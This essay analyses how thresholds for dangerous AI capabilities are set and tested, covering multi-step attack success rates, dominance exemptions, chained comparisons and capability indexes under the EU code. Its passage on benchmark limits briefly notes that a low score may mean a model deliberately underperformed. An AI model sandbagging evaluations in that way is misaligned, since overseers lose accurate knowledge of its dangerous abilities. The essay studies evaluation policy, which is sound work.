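The main objection to separate thresholds is that they cover only the abilities a developer lists. When GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI added safeguards and limited some access. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network, but Anthropic's policy no longer listed cyberattacks, so no threshold in the policy applied. A common floor would have applied equally to both models, but it would still not cover a danger that nobody had thought to list.

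### Harm that needs several abilities

Triggering safeguards on any one ability works badly when an attacker needs several abilities together. For example, suppose an attack has two steps, and a rule requires safeguards for any model that succeeds at least 80% of the time on either step. The success rates for step 2 assume that step 1 has succeeded.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Whole attack | Triggers safeguards |
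|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 70% | 70% | 49% | no |
| Model F | 85% | 10% | 8.5% | yes |

Model E is almost six times as likely to complete the attack, but only Model F triggers safeguards. Setting the threshold on the whole attack fixes this. If every step is necessary, the evaluator multiplies the success rates. If an attacker can choose between routes, the evaluator multiplies the failure rates and subtracts the result from 1. Two independent routes that each work 30% of the time give someone who tries both a success rate of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. This method orders models separately for each kind of harm. Nobody has to choose weights, because the structure of the attack determines how the scores combine.

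Estimating the rate for each step is difficult. Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for the eight phases of a network intrusion and got an overall rate of 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% that Mythos Preview achieved on the simulated network. They took the phase estimates from a study of ransomware, and they call the gap an open question. When the two methods disagree this much, relying on an end-to-end test is safer.

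The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from an industry body of AI developers, describes such tests as threat simulations. In one version, novices attempt a sequence of steps with or without a model's help, and the evaluator compares their success rates. This way, the evaluator doesn't have to guess which step is the real obstacle.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet set a defensible numerical floor. They found no test that covers the whole process, still separates the best models, and has been validated across companies. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials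 were small and came without error margins, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. High scores on knowledge tests aren't enough evidence either, because the remaining obstacles are mostly materials and hands-on skill.

Another problem is that people can combine models, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that tests of single models can miss this. Suppose one model succeeds 90% of the time at the first step of a two-step attack and 20% at the second, and another model has the reverse profile. Each completes the attack 18% of the time alone, but someone who uses the better model for each step succeeds 81% of the time. Evaluators can allow for this by testing a new model alongside the best tool already available for each of the other steps. The result will change as other models improve, but evaluators still won't need to rank those models.

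### Exemption only when an assessed model dominates

Full testing is expensive, so a developer will want to skip it for a model that is clearly no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. A dominance rule allows this only if the new model does not score higher than the assessed one on any relevant benchmark. The EU's exemption for similarly safe models resembles this rule, and the Frontier Model Forum describes a looser version as common practice. If each model scores higher than the other on some benchmark, the two are incomparable, and the developer runs the full tests on the new one.

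Without an allowance for chance, almost no model would qualify. Ignoring ties, an equally capable model has a 50% chance of scoring no higher on any given benchmark. With ten independent benchmarks, its chance of scoring no higher on all ten is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 1,000. Allowing a margin of two standard errors of the difference between the two scores raises this chance to 79%, but also lets some more capable models qualify.

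| New model compared with the assessed one | Passes with no margin | Passes with a two-standard-error margin |
|---|---|---|
| equal on all ten benchmarks | 0.1% | 79% |
| one standard error better on all ten | almost never | 18% |
| three standard errors better on one, equal on nine | almost never | 13% |

A margin stated in standard errors also rewards poor testing, because a developer could widen its own margin by asking fewer questions. For two models that each score about 60%, two standard errors of the difference between their scores come to about 10 percentage points on a benchmark of 200 questions and about 3 points on one of 2,000.

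A better rule would fix the largest acceptable gain in advance, for example at 5 points, and require the developer to show with 95% confidence on each benchmark that the true gain is smaller. An equally capable model would then pass all ten benchmarks about 56% of the time with 2,000 questions per benchmark and practically never with 200, so imprecise testing would make the exemption harder to get. The developer should also commit to a single run. Under the two-standard-error margin, a model that is one standard error better on every benchmark passes a single run 18% of the time, but would pass at least one of five independent runs 62% of the time.

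Even a precise comparison may be a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum advises that a small gain can be acceptable while the assessed model is far from a threshold, but that benchmark scores become less reliable near one. The margin should therefore never be larger than the assessed model's distance from the threshold. If the threshold is 80 and the assessed model scored 78, a 3-point margin could exempt a model that has crossed it.

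Benchmarks can also miss a new kind of ability. A model that has learned to operate a computer or help with laboratory work in a new way may be more dangerous than an older model that outscores it on written questions. A low score may also mean that the model refused to answer or deliberately underperformed. The best objection to the design is that one model can dominate another on every listed benchmark without dominating it on everything that matters, and only expert judgment can assess what the benchmarks miss.

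Developers under the EU code also don't have to publish a summary of the model report for a similarly safe model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes, so the public is less likely to notice a mistaken exemption.

### No chains of comparisons

Small exemptions can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer's original model has had a full assessment, and each later release gains 2 points on a dangerous task under a rule that exempts gains of up to 3 points.

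| Release | Total gain over the original | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | exempt | exempt |
| 2 | 4 | exempt | full assessment |
| 3 | 6 | exempt | exempt |
| 4 | 8 | exempt | full assessment |
| 5 | 10 | exempt | exempt |

If each release only has to be close to the previous one, the developer's models gain 10 points without a full assessment. A ban on chains prevents this by requiring a comparison with a fully assessed model every time, which in the example means two extra assessments. If each release gained only 1 point, three releases would be exempt and the fourth would need a full assessment, so the number of full assessments depends on how fast the models improve, not on how often the developer releases one.

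The rule also has to prevent developers from combining the best results of several assessed models into a single reference model. Suppose an attack has two steps, and a developer has assessed one model that succeeds at them 80% and 20% of the time and another that succeeds 20% and 80% of the time. Each completes the attack 16% of the time. A new model that succeeds at both steps 80% of the time is no better than the best assessed model at either step, but it completes the attack 64% of the time. The new model should get a full assessment because neither assessed model dominates it.

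Even with a ban on chains, the reference model's own assessment grows more out of date over time. The Frontier Model Forum points out that prompting methods and tools keep improving, so evaluators may be able to elicit abilities months after launch that nobody could elicit at launch. If evaluators test a new model with current tools and compare it with the old model's original scores, they will overstate the gain. If they retest the old model with the same tools, the comparison is fair, but the old model may no longer be as safe as its assessment concluded. Giving every full assessment an expiry date addresses both problems, though it also means reassessing models that may not have changed. Many developers already test more thoroughly after a set period, regardless of benchmark results.

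### Scores against a fixed set of opponents

Some dangerous abilities have no single score, because the outcome depends on who or what the model faces. A cyberattack that succeeds against one company's defences may fail against another's, and an argument that convinces one audience may not convince another. The EU code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the offence-defence balance and the vulnerability of the affected environment as sources of systemic risk.

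The danger lies in what a model can do to people and their systems, and contests between models are a poor guide to that. Evaluators can instead test every model against the same varied set of opponents and report its average success rate and its highest success rate against any one opponent.

| Success rate against | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 | Defence 4 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
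| Model G | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Model H | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 27.5% | 95% |

Model G is more dangerous if attackers choose targets at random, and Model H is more dangerous if they can search for a target with the fourth defence. A policy can cover both cases by setting one limit for the average and another for the worst case. Both limits are also useful for persuasion, because a message that persuades 2% of the public might persuade 40% of a group that makes up 5% of the population, and nobody else.

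Evaluators can easily overstate the worst case, because they select the highest success rate they measured, which may be partly luck. If a model's true success rate is 20% against each of ten defences, and evaluators make ten attempts against each, there is a 72% chance that at least one defence will fail at least four times. Evaluators should repeat the test against the apparent weak point and report only the results of the new attempts.

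The cyberattack floor of Anterola and colleagues depends heavily on the test conditions. They fix the software that runs the model, the number of attempts, and a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Performance improves steadily with more tokens, with no limit observed so far, so a model that fails ten times on this budget might succeed on a larger one. To keep one lucky attempt from deciding the result, they count a model as reaching the floor if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. For 2 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

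However, this condition adds nothing, because the lower end is above zero after even one success. In practice, one completed attack is enough, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would meet the condition 40% of the time with 10 attempts and 99% of the time with 100. One success is a defensible trigger, since no model is likely to complete 32 steps by luck. But to guard against a single rare success triggering the threshold, the rule would need to require a lower end above some figure greater than zero. A minimum of 5% would require three successes in ten attempts, which Mythos Preview achieved and GPT-5.5 did not.

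Testing on a single simulated network with a fixed way in also covers only a narrow set of defences. Attackers vary too, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends simulating both sophisticated attackers, who might strip out a model's safety training, and ordinary ones, who rely on publicly known tricks to get around it. Each combination of attacker and defence needs its own attempts, so testing 5 kinds of attacker against 10 defences, with 10 attempts at each combination, takes 500 runs per model.

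More seriously, a fixed set can't include an opponent that nobody has built yet, as KataGo's defeats showed. Developers may also find out which opponents are in the set and train their models or safeguards to do well against them. Evaluators can keep some of the opponents secret and add a team that searches for new weaknesses in each model. Results from the search are hard to compare between models, because one team may have been luckier or more skilled than another, so it is best to report them separately from the scores against the fixed set.

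### A general index that only schedules tests

A capability index can help decide when to run expensive tests even if it can't show that a model is safe. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, designed an index for the EU's AI Act, in work commissioned by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their example combines tests of general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), science (GPQA Diamond), mathematics (the hardest level of MATH) and programming (HumanEval):

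score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each benchmark result is written as a fraction, so 70% counts as 0.70. The weights come from principal component analysis and make one point on GPQA Diamond worth about 1.65 points on HumanEval. A model counts as highly capable if it reaches the score of a chosen reference model. The example uses GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating both the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

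To save money, they suggest running the benchmarks in stages and stopping early if a model does badly. This avoids unnecessary tests on models that are weak at everything, but it also lets a low score on one early benchmark exclude a model that would do well on the others. In their illustration, a model below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. Testing would therefore stop for a model with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA Diamond, 80% on MATH and 95% on HumanEval, although its full score is about 2.1, more than twice GPT-4o's. A model that specializes in science and mathematics could be missed even though it easily exceeds the threshold.

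*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion study, adds safety tests to the index. The framework's two triggers are high general capability and harmful tendencies found in targeted tests. Every model would go through cheap general benchmarks and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a general capability threshold, and any model meant for a sensitive use such as medical diagnosis, would then go through targeted tests in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

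Vanschoren warns that a model can be below the frontier in general ability and still be dangerous in one field. But the framework would exempt such a model from the tests for biological weapons if it passed the two quick checks and its developer did not intend it for a sensitive use. The gap would be smaller if the quick checks covered every listed danger.

The same difficulty arises when an index is meant only to decide when to test. If evaluators never test a model because its score is low, they are treating the score as evidence of safety, even if the policy doesn't describe it that way. How many dangerous models they miss depends on how closely the index tracks the dangerous ability. Suppose both follow a bell curve across models, 5% of models are dangerous, and evaluators test the 20% with the highest index scores.

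| Correlation between index and dangerous ability | Dangerous models that go untested |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 42% |

A low score should therefore postpone the full tests without cancelling them, and every model should still get a quick test for each listed danger. Fully testing a small random sample of low-scoring models would show how often the index misses something, which can't be learned by testing only high scorers.

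Anterola and colleagues instead use an index to track the rate of progress. Their floor for automated AI research applies when AI causes a company's models to improve at least five times as fast as the old trend for at least three months. They suggest measuring this with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They used Anthropic's own version of the index to compare Mythos Preview, which scored 161, with Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 about four and a half months earlier. The scores rose at a rate of about 44 points a year, or 2.66 times the earlier rate of about 16. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the floor.

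They argue that this matches Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress, because three months at five times the normal rate produces as much extra progress as a year at twice the rate. But a company that progressed at twice the normal rate for ten years would never reach the fivefold threshold. Anthropic declared its threshold met in November 2026, when METR's estimate of its speed-up was only about 2. All three companies might accept the fivefold rule as a minimum, but it would leave a long period of faster progress without a common response.

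### When one index is enough

Each of these designs adds tests, records or arguments, so a regulator might reasonably prefer one cheap index with one cutoff. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest excluding any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Trials with human participants or simulated attacks need far more time and expertise.

An index is also hard to game through the choice of tests if the regulator fixes the benchmarks. Under separate thresholds or a dominance rule, a developer that selects its own tests can leave out those likely to count against it. A developer could still make its model score low on purpose, but developers also use these benchmarks to advertise, so it would lose customers. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also ban training on the test questions and replace the developer's result with the regulator's if the regulator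 gets a much higher score with the same methods.

An index is usually right because strong models tend to be strong at most things. The result in the EU proposal changed little when the researchers removed benchmarks or models from the data, and they found that equal weights would do almost as well. When the scores agree this closely, the choice of weights is not worth a long argument.

The reply is convincing when the models are far apart in capability and a mistake leads only to an unnecessary test. The approach works well for deciding which of several hundred models to examine this month. It also suits dangers that require broad competence, such as the ability to run a research project from start to finish, better than dangers that a narrow skill could make possible.

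An index is hardest to justify for leading models, where thresholds matter most, because these models are often close together and a developer can train one for a single field without raising its general score much. It is least suitable for granting exemptions, since a dangerous model could then be put into use without any targeted test if the index missed one ability. A regulator with little money could still start with an index, as long as developers must report training a model for a dangerous field even if it scores low.
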